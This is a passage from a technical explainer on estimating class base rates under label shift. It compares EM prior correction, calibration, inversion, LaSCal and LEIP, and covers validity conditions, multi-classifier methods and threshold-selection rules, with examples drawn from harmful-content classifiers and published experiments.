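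They tested this on image classifiers. One experiment used CIFAR-10, a dataset of images in ten classes, and drew new class shares at random, so a few classes often dominated. The table gives the median squared error, multiplied by 1,000, in the estimated ratio of new share to old share, with 8,000 labelled and 8,000 unlabelled images. For black box shift estimation and RLLS, it shows the versions that use scores.

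| Calibration before estimating | EM | Black box shift estimation | RLLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Temperature scaling | 6.93 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Temperature scaling with a constant for each class | 0.22 | 1.04 | 0.93 |

Without calibration, EM's error was almost nine times that of the other methods. Temperature scaling alone barely helped. Also adding a constant for each class, which Alexandari and colleagues call bias-corrected temperature scaling, cut EM's error to about a quarter of the lowest error from either of the other methods. For two classes this is the same as Platt scaling, an older method that multiplies the log-odds by one fitted number and adds another.

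On a similar dataset with 100 classes, EM with bias-corrected calibration had about half the error of RLLS when the shift was extreme. However, RLLS was more accurate when the shift was mild and 10,000 labelled images were available, with an error of 0.073 against 0.088.

The constant matters so much because EM compares the average score with the old base rate. If the scores are too high on average, their initial average is above π₀ even when nothing has changed since training. EM then raises its estimate of the base rate, corrects the scores upwards and indicates a shift that never happened. Alexandari and colleagues prove that, given enough data and no shift, EM settles on the π₀ it started from only if π₀ equals the average score on the old population. They therefore recommend setting π₀ to that average rather than to the true share of positives. This average is the "implicit prior" that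 Iqbal and colleagues use for language models.

EM can sharply reduce accuracy if the old class shares don't match the classifier's average scores. In a test on photographs of the retina, graded from healthy to severe disease, Alexandari and colleagues used 500 labelled images for temperature scaling and then changed the share of healthy eyes from 73% to 90%. EM raised accuracy by 1.6 percentage points when they used the average scores as the old class shares, but lowered it by 91.4 points when they used the true shares. With bias-corrected calibration, accuracy rose by 3.6 points with either choice, because fitting the constants by maximum likelihood makes the average score for each class equal its true share on the calibration set.

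### A reassessment on news stories

Esuli, Molinari and Sebastiani (2020), in *A Critical Reassessment of the Saerens-Latinne-Decaestecker Algorithm for Posterior Probability Adjustment*, tested EM on a much larger scale after it failed to improve scores in some of their earlier work. They used Reuters news stories on 37 topics. For each topic they drew 500 pairs of training and test sets, with 1,000 stories in each set, and chose the topic's base rate at random in both sets. They tested four learning methods, three of them both with and without calibration, for a total of 129,500 two-class runs.

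EM reduced the average error in the base rate by 43.5% for calibrated classifiers but increased it by 72.7% for uncalibrated ones. The baseline was a simple count of the stories that the classifier assigned to the topic. Even logistic regression, which usually gives fairly well calibrated scores, needed Platt scaling. On a scale from 0 to 1, EM raised its error from 0.005 to 0.013 without Platt scaling and lowered it from 0.008 to 0.002 with it. The experiment compared EM only with the uncorrected count, so it doesn't show whether inversion would have done better.

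The corrected scores also improved when the classifiers were calibrated. Esuli and colleagues split the squared error of the scores into a part due to miscalibration and a part due to the classifier's limited ability to separate the classes. With scores grouped into equal-sized bins, EM reduced miscalibration by about 80% on average and left the other part unchanged, as expected from a correction that preserves the ranking.

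EM's benefit disappeared with more classes. For calibrated classifiers, its estimates of the class shares were 12.7% worse than those from counting when there were five classes, and 251% worse with all 37. Esuli and colleagues conclude that EM is worth using only when the scores are calibrated, there are about five classes at most, and the shift is large enough.

This seems to contradict the good results of Alexandari and colleagues with 10 and 100 classes. The amount of data may explain much of the difference. A training set of 1,000 stories on 37 topics has only about 27 stories per topic for both learning the class and calibrating its scores, whereas the image experiments used thousands of labelled images for calibration alone. For two classes, the studies agree on calibrating first, with a method that can shift the average score, and then running EM.

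A later study by the same group found that this advice isn't enough in active learning, where developers save effort by labelling the cases that a classifier rates most relevant or most uncertain. In *Active learning and the Saerens-Latinne-Decaestecker algorithm*, Molinari, Esuli and Sebastiani (2022) report that EM failed to improve the scores of classifiers trained this way. They attribute the failure to how the chosen cases are distributed, not to the size of the change in base rate. Choosing cases by their content changes the mix within each class, which breaks the label shift assumption.

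### Checking calibration without live labels

An engineer who has estimated the base rate and corrected the scores may still want to know whether the result is calibrated on live traffic. Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2024), in *LaSCal*, show how to estimate this without live labels if label shift holds. For two classes, their estimate of how often cases with a given score are positive is

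(π/π₀) × (share of old cases that are positive and have that score) ÷ (share of live cases that have that score).

In the half-harmful test of 10,000 outputs, 400 were harmful and scored 0.8, a share of 0.04. The base rate fell from 50% to 1%, so π/π₀ is 0.02 and the numerator is 0.04 × 0.02 = 0.0008. In live traffic, 206 of 10,000 outputs scored 0.8, a share of 0.0206. Dividing 0.0008 by 0.0206 gives 0.039, which is the true frequency. The engineer needs to count the 206 outputs but not label them. The estimate of π comes from a method such as RLLS, and any error in it changes the estimated frequency proportionally. If the estimate is twice the true base rate, the estimated frequency doubles at every score.

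Popordanoska and colleagues then choose the temperature that makes the scores match these estimated frequencies as closely as possible. They tested the method, LaSCal, on image classifiers trained with classes of unequal size, on Amazon reviews labelled by star rating, and on wildlife photographs labelled by species. In all the live populations, the classes were equally common. The table gives the calibration error, summed over classes, multiplied by 100 and averaged over four networks.

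| Data | No calibration | Temperature scaling on old data | EM with bias-corrected calibration | LaSCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, 10 classes | 10.62 | 4.88 | 4.39 | 4.63 |
| Images, 100 classes | 70.47 | 28.54 | 26.43 | 5.87 |
| Amazon reviews | 19.19 | 6.10 | 3.05 | 3.38 |
| Wildlife photographs | 19.36 | 17.33 | 19.31 | 14.71 |

EM was slightly better on the ten-class images and the reviews, and LaSCal was better on the other two datasets. With 100 classes, where LaSCal's gain was huge, its temperature was also much higher than the other methods', which Popordanoska and colleagues suspect is a quirk of the optimization. A high temperature pushes every score towards 1/100, the base rate of each class in this population, so part of the gain may have come from making the scores less informative.

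The two-class test is closer to the setting of most threshold-based classifiers. Popordanoska and colleagues trained a network to find tumours in images of lymph node tissue, with five healthy images for every tumour image, then raised the share of tumours in the live data until there were four tumour images for every healthy one. The estimated calibration error stayed close to the value calculated from labels, though the estimate became more variable as the shift grew. They suggest that the method needs about 4,000 cases. With 1,000, it tended to overstate the error.

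### Updating the base rate case by case

EM corrects all the scores at once and averages them. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, April 2026) presents a method, LEIP, that instead works through the cases in order of confidence. LEIP starts with the cases where the classifier's top score is highest and counts their predicted labels to get a first estimate of the class shares. The size of this first group depends on the class the classifier recognizes least well. If the classifier correctly identifies 80% of that class in the calibration set, the first group is the most confident 80% of cases.

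LEIP then takes the remaining cases one by one, in order of decreasing confidence. It applies the prior correction to each case with the current estimate, adds the resulting label to the count and updates the estimate. At the end, it corrects every case with the final estimate and counts the labels again.

Zhang and colleagues compared LEIP with EM and RLLS on CIFAR-10 and on handwritten digits, using 50 random sets of class shares for each level of shift. The figures are mean squared errors in the ratio of new share to old share, multiplied by 1,000, for CIFAR-10 under extreme shift with 2,500 labelled images. Vector scaling is a more flexible method that fits a multiplier and a constant for each class.

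| Calibration | RLLS | EM | LEIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.27 | 14.06 | 12.62 |
| Temperature scaling | 5.03 | 9.53 | 7.57 |
| Bias-corrected temperature scaling | 4.66 | 3.16 | 2.07 |
| Vector scaling | 4.07 | 0.89 | 0.78 |

Counting predicted labels had an error of 50.1. RLLS again performed best without bias-corrected calibration, and LEIP improved on EM in every row. The improvement was larger under mild shift, where LEIP's error was 0.33 and EM's was 1.15 with bias-corrected temperature scaling. Zhang and colleagues describe LEIP as consistently better than EM, which holds in their tables when the calibration is bias-corrected. On the handwritten digits, EM was often slightly ahead when the scores were uncalibrated or only temperature-scaled.

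LEIP relies on the classifier being almost always right about its most confident cases, which isn't true of the 100 cases scored 0.9 and 0.1. The classifier is equally confident about all of them, so LEIP starts by counting 26 positives. Correcting the scores to a base rate of 26% leaves the high ones above 0.5 and the low ones below it, so no label changes and the final estimate stays at the flagged rate of 26%. EM and inversion both give 20% because they allow for the false positives among the 26. This problem is likely when positives are rare, since even a few confident false alarms can outnumber the real cases. Zhang and colleagues tested only ten-class problems.

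They also used the estimated class shares, from any of the three methods, to correct the classifier's decisions. Under extreme shift, accuracy rose slightly, but the average TPR across classes fell substantially because the corrected classifier assigned fewer cases to the classes that had become rare. Under milder shifts, accuracy hardly changed. TPR can fall even when the estimates are exact, because the correction minimizes total errors unless the threshold gives misses extra weight.

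## When the correction is valid

The prior correction and the methods for estimating a base rate work only under certain conditions. An engineer can check most of these with the calibration set and a count of the unlabelled cases, but can't check label shift this way because it concerns live cases that nobody has labelled.

### Conditions an engineer can check

The classifier must flag positives and negatives at different rates. Inversion divides by J, the difference between those rates, so it gives no answer when J is 0, for example when the threshold is so high that no case is flagged. For any number of classes, Lipton and colleagues require an invertible confusion matrix, and they note that using average scores may still work when counting flags does not. Lecestre (2025), in *Robust Label Shift Quantification*, gives the underlying requirement that the classes' distributions be linearly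 independent. Two classes meet it if their distributions differ at all. With three classes, it also rules out a class whose distribution is a mixture of the other two.

A J close to 0 is almost as bad. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) reports an average J of 0.41 for a language-model judge on pairs of answers that people had compared, but only 0.05 on the correctness of code. The standard error of inversion is inversely proportional to J, so at the same flagged rate, the estimate for code would need about 67 times as many cases to be equally precise.

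The calibration set also has to contain both classes, because the TPR comes from its positives and the FPR from its negatives. When positives are rare, small random samples often contain none. For example, if 0.05% of messages are positive, a random sample of 2,000 has no positives about 37% of the time. An engineer can collect positives deliberately, provided they resemble the positives in live traffic.

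EM needs scores calibrated on the old population. Moreo tested EM on a spam dataset with naive Bayes, a simple classifier known for poor calibration. EM's average error in the base rate was 11.9 percentage points, the same as for counting flags, while inversion with average scores was off by 2.4 points. EM probably did poorly because naive Bayes gives many scores very close to 0 or 1, which the prior correction hardly changes. Bias-corrected temperature scaling did not help in this case.

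Finally, both the labelled and unlabelled samples have to be large enough. Vaz, Izbicki and Stern (2018) prove in *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift* that, even under label shift, no method's worst-case squared error can shrink faster than in inverse proportion to the size of the smaller sample. For the chatbot classifier at a base rate of 1%, inversion on 1,000 unlabelled outputs has a standard error of 0.87 percentage points, almost as large as the base rate. With 10,000 outputs, it is 0.28 points. Both figures assume the error rates are known exactly. Measuring the FPR on 5,000 harmless outputs adds a standard error of 0.36 points, which more unlabelled outputs cannot reduce.

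### When the cases within a class change

Label shift requires the cases within each class to be distributed as before. Vaz and colleagues show that inversion needs only the classifier's predictions to keep their distribution within each class, which is a weaker condition. For example, harmful outputs could move to a new subject without affecting the estimate if the classifier still flagged 90% of them.

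Suppose instead that a third of the harmful outputs in live traffic are so subtle that they get the same scores as harmless ones. The classifier flags 90% of the obvious cases but only 5% of the subtle ones, so its TPR falls to about 0.62. If the true base rate is 1%, an engineer who still uses 0.90 will estimate it as 0.67%.

The FPR can change too. Live traffic might contain more harmless outputs that look harmful, such as answers to nurses' questions about drug doses. If the FPR in deployment is 0.06 instead of 0.05, inversion with the old error rates estimates a true base rate of 1% as about 2.2%. Measuring the FPR one point too low causes a similar error.

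The general error follows from the equation for the flagged rate. Let ΔTPR and ΔFPR be the amounts by which the live rates exceed those in the calibration set. The flagged rate is then

π × (TPR + ΔTPR) + (1 − π) × (FPR + ΔFPR).

Subtracting the old FPR and dividing by the old J gives

estimate = π + [π × ΔTPR + (1 − π) × ΔFPR] ÷ J.

If only the FPR has changed, the error is (1 − π) × ΔFPR ÷ J. In the example this is 0.99 × 0.01 ÷ 0.85, or 1.16 percentage points.

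| True base rate | Estimate if the live FPR is 0.06 | Estimate if a third of positives score like negatives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.28% | 0.07% |
| 1% | 2.16% | 0.67% |
| 10% | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 33.3% |

The subtle positives lower the estimate by a third at every base rate. The change in FPR hardly matters at a base rate of 50%, but it makes a base rate of 0.1% look almost 13 times as high.

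A steady error in the FPR does less damage to trends. If the live FPR stays at 0.06 while the base rate rises from 1% to 2%, the estimate rises from 2.16% to 3.15%, close to the true increase of one percentage point. But if the FPR drifts from 0.05 to 0.06 while the base rate stays at 1%, the estimate roughly doubles.

The calibration set can also give the wrong error rates if it weights cases differently from the quantity being estimated. Pinterest measures the share of views that go to violating content, so popular posts count for more. Dobi and colleagues warn that if the labelling model's errors are related to how many views a post gets, error rates from a convenient validation set will give the wrong correction. Suppose a tenth of harmless posts get half the views, and the FPR is 0.3% on those posts and 0.1% on the rest. The FPR then averages 0.12% over posts but 0.2% over views. If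 the TPR is 0.90 and the true base rate is 0.1%, an engineer who used the 0.12% figure would estimate the base rate as 0.19%.

The same concern applies when researchers use one calibration set to correct a language-model judge's ratings of several models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that moderate differences in the judge's error rates between models can materially distort the corrected results.

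### One equation with three unknowns

The flagged rate alone is not enough to detect any of these changes, because it gives one equation with three unknowns (π, TPR and FPR). A flagged rate of 5.85% fits a base rate of 1% with the error rates from the test. It also fits a base rate of 0% with an FPR of 5.85%, a base rate of 5.85% with a perfect classifier, and a base rate of 100% with a TPR of 5.85%.

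Limits on the error rates still narrow the possibilities. Suppose the TPR lies between t₁ and t₂ and the FPR between f₁ and f₂, with t₁ above f₂. A higher TPR means that fewer positives are enough to explain the flags, and a higher FPR means that more of the flags are false. Raising either rate therefore lowers the base rate that fits, so

(flagged rate − f₂) ÷ (t₂ − f₂) ≤ π ≤ (flagged rate − f₁) ÷ (t₁ − f₁),

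with anything below 0 replaced by 0 and anything above 1 by 1. No narrower interval is possible without more information, since every base rate inside it fits some permitted pair of error rates.

If the flagged rate is 5.85%, the TPR is between 0.80 and 0.95, and the FPR is between 0.04 and 0.06, the base rate could be anything from 0 to 2.4%. Knowing that the TPR is exactly 0.90 would lower the upper limit only to 2.2%. Narrowing the FPR to between 0.049 and 0.051 instead would put the base rate between 0.83% and 1.26%. These ranges ignore sampling error in the flagged rate, which would widen them.

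The limits can also be wrong. For example, if the classifier flagged 3% of a large live sample, the FPR could not be as high as 0.04, whatever the base rate.

Epidemiologists need such intervals because the reference test that defines who is ill is often imperfect, which leaves the accuracy of a new test uncertain. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) derives the narrowest possible limits on prevalence in that situation. Mistakes in a calibration set's human labels cause the same problem. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) adds a limit on how selectively people were tested. Applied to early COVID-19, its method gave limits on prevalence narrow enough to contradict some of the bolder speculation at the time. An engineer would need a similar limit on selectivity if the unlabelled sample consisted of,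 for example, outputs that users had reported.

Evaluators can combine such limits with a small number of trusted labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses constrained maximum likelihood to estimate a model's failure rate along with the judge's TPR and FPR. It draws on a small set of examples with both human and judge labels and a much larger set with only judge labels.

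### Using several classifiers

Several classifiers can supply the missing equations if their errors are independent, meaning that among positives, and separately among negatives, one classifier's flag gives no information about another's. With m classifiers there are 2m + 1 unknowns: a TPR and an FPR for each, and one base rate. The observed frequencies of the flag combinations give 2^m − 1 equations. Two classifiers therefore give 3 equations for 5 unknowns, and three give 7 equations for 7 unknowns.

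Dawid and Skene (1979) were perhaps the first to pose the problem in this form, and they solved it with an EM algorithm that might stop at a local maximum. Hui and Walter (1980) showed that two diagnostic tests are enough if doctors apply both in two populations with different prevalences. Each population gives three equations, which makes six equations for six unknowns. This requires each test to have the same TPR and FPR in both populations, which is again a form of label shift.

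Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, gave a simpler method based on covariances. The covariance of two classifiers' flags is the share of cases that both flag minus the product of their flagged rates. If A and B make independent errors, it equals

π(1 − π) × J_A × J_B.

The corresponding three-way quantity is the average product of the three flags' deviations from their flagged rates. It equals

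π(1 − π)(1 − 2π) × J_A × J_B × J_C.

Suppose classifiers A, B and C flag 26%, 32% and 30% of cases. The covariances are 0.0768 for A and B, 0.064 for A and C, and 0.048 for B and C, and the three-way quantity is 0.02304. Squaring the three-way quantity and dividing by the product of the three covariances cancels every J and leaves

(1 − 2π)² ÷ [π(1 − π)] = 2.25.

This equation has two solutions, π = 0.2 and π = 0.8. The covariances then give the size of each J but not its sign, and the flagged rates give the TPRs and FPRs. Two complete solutions remain:

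| Base rate | A: TPR, FPR | B: TPR, FPR | C: TPR, FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.70, 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.10, 0.90 | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.20, 0.70 |

Either 20% of cases are positive and all three classifiers are good, or 80% are positive and all three are reversed. Both solutions predict the same frequency for every combination of flags, so we can't tell them apart by collecting more unlabelled data. If only one classifier were reversed, its covariances with the other two would be negative, but we still couldn't tell which side was right. Jaffe and colleagues resolve this ambiguity by assuming that more than half of the classifiers are better than chance. This assumption fails if an engineer reads the safety scores of all three programs as harm scores. Checking a few labelled cases will usually reveal that mistake.

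Independence is harder to achieve, especially when positives are rare. At a base rate of 1%, two classifiers that both have a J of 0.85 have a covariance of only about 0.007. If their FPRs are both 5%, a correlation of 0.15 between their false alarms adds about the same amount. Classifiers trained on similar data may well have errors this correlated, and the method would treat the resulting agreement as evidence of real positives or better classifiers.

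Jaffe and colleagues also tested their method on real data, using ten classifiers that distinguished gamma rays from background signals in 19,000 cases. They used the estimated error rates to combine the classifiers' labels. The combined labels' balanced accuracy was about two percentage points higher than with an earlier covariance method, and both methods beat a majority vote, even though the classifiers' errors were not exactly independent. The test measured the accuracy of the combined labels, so it is weak evidence about the accuracy of the estimated base rate. It also doesn't cover very rare positives, for which they note that the estimates of TPR and FPR become unstable.

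### Tests for label shift

Unlabelled data can sometimes refute label shift but can never confirm it. Under label shift, the distribution of live scores must be a mixture of the old distributions for positives and negatives. In the half-harmful test, 8% of harmful outputs and 2% of harmless ones scored 0.8, so the share of live outputs with that score must lie between 2% and 8%, apart from sampling error. No base rate could explain a share of 10%. Every band of scores must also imply the same base rate. Vaz and colleagues developed a formal test based on their weaker condition.

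This test can pass even when an assumption is false. If a third of harmful outputs score exactly like harmless ones, the live scores are still an exact mixture of the two old distributions, but in the proportions expected for a base rate of 0.67%. Every threshold therefore gives the same wrong estimate.

Another check is whether the AUROC has changed. Tasche points out that label shift leaves it unchanged, so a different AUROC in the new population rules out label shift. However, measuring the new AUROC directly requires labels. With the subtle harmful outputs, the idealized classifier's AUROC would fall from 0.98 to 0.82, but an engineer with enough labelled live cases to discover this could use them to remeasure the TPR and FPR.

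Tasche's implied AUROC can be computed without new labels. In the credit example, it was 0.93 after the prior correction and 0.80 in the old portfolio. The mismatch correctly indicates that the label shift assumption does not hold.

An unchanged AUROC doesn't establish label shift, however. Suppose that in deployment the idealized classifier's scores all rise by 1 in log-odds, perhaps because live outputs are longer. The ranking of cases stays the same, so the AUROC does too. But at a threshold of 0.5, the FPR rises from 6.7% to 12.2%, and inversion gives a base rate of 7.3% when the true rate is 1%. The mixture check would help here, because the estimates from different thresholds should agree under label shift, and a threshold of 0.98 gives about 2%.

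The likelihood-ratio test of Saerens and colleagues can't check whether label shift holds, because it assumes that only the base rate can have changed. Lipton and colleagues propose a similar test, which compares the classifier's outputs in the two populations, and they prove that under label shift the outputs have the same distribution only if the class shares are the same. If the base rate stays at 1% but the FPR rises from 5% to 6%, the flagged rate in 10,000 live outputs will on average be more than four standard errors above its old value, and the test would wrongly indicate that the base rate had changed. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) states that a change in the observed cases implies a change in the class shares only if the distribution within each class is fixed.

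*Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) tests whether incoming data are consistent with a correction that an engineer has already chosen. The engineer can look at the result at any time without fixing a sample size in advance. The test does not estimate the size of the shift, and data can be consistent with more than one correction.

### Label shift and covariate shift

Under covariate shift, the mix of features changes, but cases with the same features are positive as often as before. If the scores are the exact probabilities given those features, they stay calibrated, and their average is the new base rate. Applying the prior correction would make them wrong.

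In the EM example, 26 of the 100 cases scored 0.9 and 74 scored 0.1. If the cause is label shift, the base rate is 20% and a score of 0.9 becomes 0.69. If it is covariate shift, the score stays at 0.9 and the base rate is 0.26 × 0.9 + 0.74 × 0.1, or 30.8%. Both explanations fit the scores perfectly, so choosing between them requires labels or knowledge of how the cases arise.

Lipton and colleagues suggest that label shift is plausible when the class causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms, and covariate shift when the features cause the class. For example, if smoking became more common, lung disease would too, but the risk for a given smoker might stay the same.

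Moreo compared methods under both kinds of shift. To simulate covariate shift, Moreo trained language models to recognize positive reviews on one website, then tested them on samples of 250 reviews with a growing share from another site. To simulate label shift, Moreo randomly varied the base rate in ten tabular datasets between 0 and 100%. The table shows the average error in the estimated base rate, in percentage points, for one example of each shift. The label-shift methods are inversion with average scores, EM, and KDEy, which finds the mixture of old score distributions closest to the new one. TransCal, a calibration method designed for covariate shift, estimates the base rate by averaging the scores it produces.

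| Method | Film reviews, from IMDb to Rotten Tomatoes (covariate shift) | White wine quality (label shift) |
|---|---|---|
| Counting flags | 9.7 | 17.2 |
| Three label-shift methods | 13.0–16.0 | 2.9–3.4 |
| Average of TransCal's scores | 3.8 | 21.4 |

Under covariate shift, the label-shift methods performed worse than no correction. Across all datasets, TransCal ranked first of thirteen methods under covariate shift and last under label shift.

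TransCal's success under covariate shift is less impressive than it looks, because half the reviews on every website were positive and the true base rate therefore stayed close to 50%. Always guessing 50% would have given an average error of about 2.5 points, which is lower than TransCal's 3.8. Under label shift, the same guess would have been off by about 25 points, and TransCal's error was usually around 20. TransCal may therefore have done well on the reviews partly by pulling its estimates towards 50%. The label-shift methods still performed badly on the reviews, estimating large changes in a base rate that had hardly moved.

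Moreo concludes that an engineer needs to be fairly sure which kind of shift has occurred before choosing a method. One method, DoC, did reasonably well under both kinds. It learns from artificial samples how a classifier's confidence relates to its accuracy, but Moreo generated those samples differently for each kind of shift, so DoC's results also depended on knowing which kind to expect.

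## Choosing a threshold without estimating the base rate

An engineer who can't tell which kind of shift has occurred, or who has too few cases to estimate the base rate π reliably, still has to choose a threshold. Several common rules don't require a value for π, but using any of them amounts to assuming one. If the true base rate is far from the assumed value, the rule can do worse than flagging nothing. Most of the rules also use a TPR or FPR measured beforehand, so they work only if those rates hold in deployment.

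### Fixing the false positive rate

One rule caps the false positive rate (FPR) using only known negatives, which are easy to collect when positives are rare. The engineer picks a target FPR, scores negatives that the classifier has not trained on, and sets the threshold at the lowest score for which the share of negatives scoring higher is no more than the target. With 10,000 harmless outputs and a target of 1%, the threshold is the 9,900th-lowest score, and the classifier flags anything above it.

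The true FPR can be somewhat higher than the target because the negatives are only a sample. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

FPR ≤ q + √[ln(2/δ) ÷ 2m].

For 10,000 negatives and 95% confidence, the square root is 1.4 percentage points, so the FPR is at most 2.4%. With 1,000 negatives, the limit is 5.3%. The bound is loose because it covers every threshold at once. If no two scores are equal, an exact calculation for the chosen threshold gives limits of about 1.2% with 10,000 negatives and 1.7% with 1,000.

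As in Axelsson's example, a cap on the FPR doesn't guarantee high precision when positives are rare. With an FPR of 1%, a TPR of 70% and a base rate of 0.1%, a million messages yield 700 true positives and 9,990 false positives, so precision is about 6.5%.

Capping the FPR doesn't guarantee a useful TPR either. Chen, Kur and colleagues built detectors that learn only from safe examples and score a language model's internal activations by how unusual they are. At an FPR of 5%, the simpler of their two main detectors caught 26% to 68% of unsafe cases, depending on the model it was monitoring. Its AUROC was a poor guide to its TPR. The AUROC was higher on Llama 3 8B than on Ministral 8B (0.937 against 0.914), but the TPR was much lower (46% against 68%).

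The rule also assumes that the known negatives resemble those in deployment. Chen, Kur and colleagues took the threshold that flagged 5% of familiar safe data and applied it to harmless text from two sources that the detector had not seen. The FPR on this text was between 12% and 92%, again depending on the model. One reason is that the FPR at a single threshold varies widely between kinds of negatives. On Llama 3 8B, the detector sorted cases into clusters with similar activations, 98 of which held at least ten safe cases. The threshold flagged no safe cases in 71 of these clusters and more than half of them in seven others. The overall 5% is an average over the clusters, so it changes when the mix of harmless traffic does.

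Rescaling the scores separately in each cluster reduced the FPR on the new sources to 4.1% or less on every model. But the rescaling used labels for 1% of the unsafe cases and 1% of the new harmless ones, so it loses the rule's main advantage of needing no positives.

### Maximizing J

Choosing the threshold with the largest J maximizes balanced accuracy, which equals plain accuracy when half of all cases are positive. The calibration set can have any mix of classes, but the rule still implicitly assumes a base rate of 50%, because it picks the threshold that makes the fewest errors at that rate.

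Other combinations of base rate and costs lead to the same threshold. The average cost per case is

π × cost(FN) × (1 − TPR) + (1 − π) × cost(FP) × FPR,

and maximizing J minimizes it whenever π × cost(FN) equals (1 − π) × cost(FP). At a base rate of 1%, this means that a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. At 0.1%, it means 999 times. An engineer who believes that a miss is 20 times as bad, and maximizes J anyway, is in effect assuming a base rate of 1/21, or 4.8%.

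This objection applies to using J for decisions about individual cases. Collot and colleagues recommend J for choosing judges that will compare rates of harm, where the size of J determines how clearly a difference between rates shows up.

### Equalizing the error rates

A more cautious aim is to limit the error rate at the worst possible base rate. A classifier's error rate is the average of its miss rate (1 − TPR) and its FPR, weighted by π and 1 − π. It can't exceed the larger of these rates, and when the two differ, it reaches the larger only if every case belongs to the same class. Raising the threshold increases the miss rate and lowers the FPR, so the worst-case error rate is lowest where the two are equal. Statisticians call this choice of threshold the minimax rule.

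The table adds a third, lower threshold to the two already given for the chatbot classifier.

| Threshold | TPR | FPR | J | Error rate at the worst base rate | Errors in 10,000 outputs at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 30% | 129 |
| Current | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 10% | 505 |
| Lower | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.84 | 8% | 800 |

Capping the FPR at 1% requires the higher threshold, maximizing J selects the current one, and the minimax rule selects the lower one. The lower threshold gets 8% of cases wrong at every base rate, as long as its TPR and FPR stay the same. But it makes the fewest errors of the three only when at least 60% of cases are positive. At a base rate of 1%, it makes six times as many errors as the higher threshold.

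When the two kinds of error differ in cost, the rule sets the threshold so that cost(FN) × (1 − TPR) equals cost(FP) × FPR. The engineer can also restrict the worst case to a plausible range of base rates. At a fixed threshold, the average cost is a linear function of π, so the worst base rate is always at one end of the range. For the idealized classifier used earlier, with a miss 20 times as bad as a false alarm and a base rate between 0.1% and 10%, the worst base rate is 10%, so the minimax threshold for the range is the best threshold for that base rate.

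### Averaging over a range of base rates

The worst case may be very unlikely, so an engineer may prefer a rule that does well on average over the plausible range of base rates. Flores and colleagues propose such an average for evaluating medical classifiers. An expert sets lower and upper bounds on the base rate, and the average weights all values between them equally on the log-odds scale. For a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, about half the weight falls below 1 in 1,000, compared with only about 9% if the weight were spread evenly over the base rate itself.

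For each base rate in the range, the method applies the prior correction and the cost rule, then calculates the net benefit, meaning the value of the correct decisions measured in true positives. Flores and colleagues prove that the average net benefit over the range has a simple formula. The ordinary log score, a standard measure of probability forecasts, also amounts to an average over base rates, but over a range too wide to be useful in medicine. Clipping the scores at limits set by the two ends of the chosen range restricts the average to that range.

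The result also indicates where calibration matters. If the base rate is between 0.1% and 10% and a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold on scores from a test set that is half positive is between 0.31 and 0.98. An error in a score outside that range can change a decision only if it moves the score into the range or to the other side of it.

This average lets the threshold change with the base rate, so the method suits a hospital that is choosing a classifier now and will learn its base rate later. Flores and colleagues state that their framework presumes a known base rate at deployment. An engineer who never learns the base rate needs one threshold for the whole range, and can choose the one with the lowest average cost. The cost at a fixed threshold is linear in the base rate, so its average over any range equals the cost at the average base rate. For a range of 0.1%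 to 10%, the average base rate is 2.2% with equal weight on the log-odds scale, and about 5% with equal weight on the base rate itself. The engineer therefore has to guess a distribution for the base rate instead of a single value, but only the mean of that distribution affects the threshold.

Costs may be uncertain too. Flores and colleagues keep the ratio of costs fixed in their main formula because averaging over costs as well produces expressions they consider hard to interpret, and they leave a more practical version to future work. For a single threshold the arithmetic is easier, but the answer depends on the unit. Say a miss is equally likely to be 10 or 40 times as bad as a false alarm. If the unit is a false alarm, the average cost of a miss is 25. If the unit is a miss, the average cost of a false alarm is 0.0625, which makes a miss only 16 times as bad. The engineer has to decide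 which error has the more stable cost and use that error as the unit.

### Cutting at the median

Some pipelines flag the top half of the scores. This method needs no labels and still works if every score shifts by the same amount. It always flags 50% of cases, whatever the true base rate.

Take a classifier that ranks perfectly, with every positive above every negative, and a base rate below one half. The top half contains all the positives. The rest of it, a share 0.5 − π of all cases, consists of false alarms, and there are no other errors. Accuracy is therefore

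1 − (0.5 − π) = 0.5 + π.

At a base rate of 1%, a classifier with an AUROC of 1 has an accuracy of 51% and a precision of 2% if its threshold flags half of all cases. Flagging nothing would give an accuracy of 99%.

In *Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents*, Charoenphakdee, Wanvarie and colleagues (2019) train classifiers on keywords and unlabelled text. A classifier can learn to rank documents from such data, but they argue that finding the best threshold for accuracy or F1 is theoretically impossible without a further assumption. They instead flag the highest-scoring share π of documents, where π is the base rate, so their method requires knowing π. The number of flags then equals the number of positives, so there are as many false alarms as misses, and precision equals the TPR.

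The table shows how the F1 score, averaged over the two classes and multiplied by 100, changes when the assumed share is wrong. The test data were newsgroup posts, 11% of which were about baseball or hockey, and sentences, half of which were positive.

| Share of cases flagged | Newsgroup posts (11% positive) | Sentences (50% positive) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91.2 | 51.2 |
| 50% | 52.7 | 80.1 |
| 90% | 20.5 | 51.8 |

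Setting the threshold at the median score was the best choice for the sentences but a bad one for the newsgroup posts, even though the classifier ranked the posts better (AUROC of 0.964, versus 0.881 for the sentences).

If π is unknown or likely to change, Charoenphakdee and colleagues advise judging a classifier by its AUROC or by its precision among a fixed number of top-scoring cases. Among the 100 newsgroup posts with the highest scores, an average of 99.5 were positive. A moderation team with time to review 100 messages a day could set its threshold so that only the 100 highest-scoring messages are above it. This doesn't indicate how many positives fall below the threshold.

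### The base rate behind each rule

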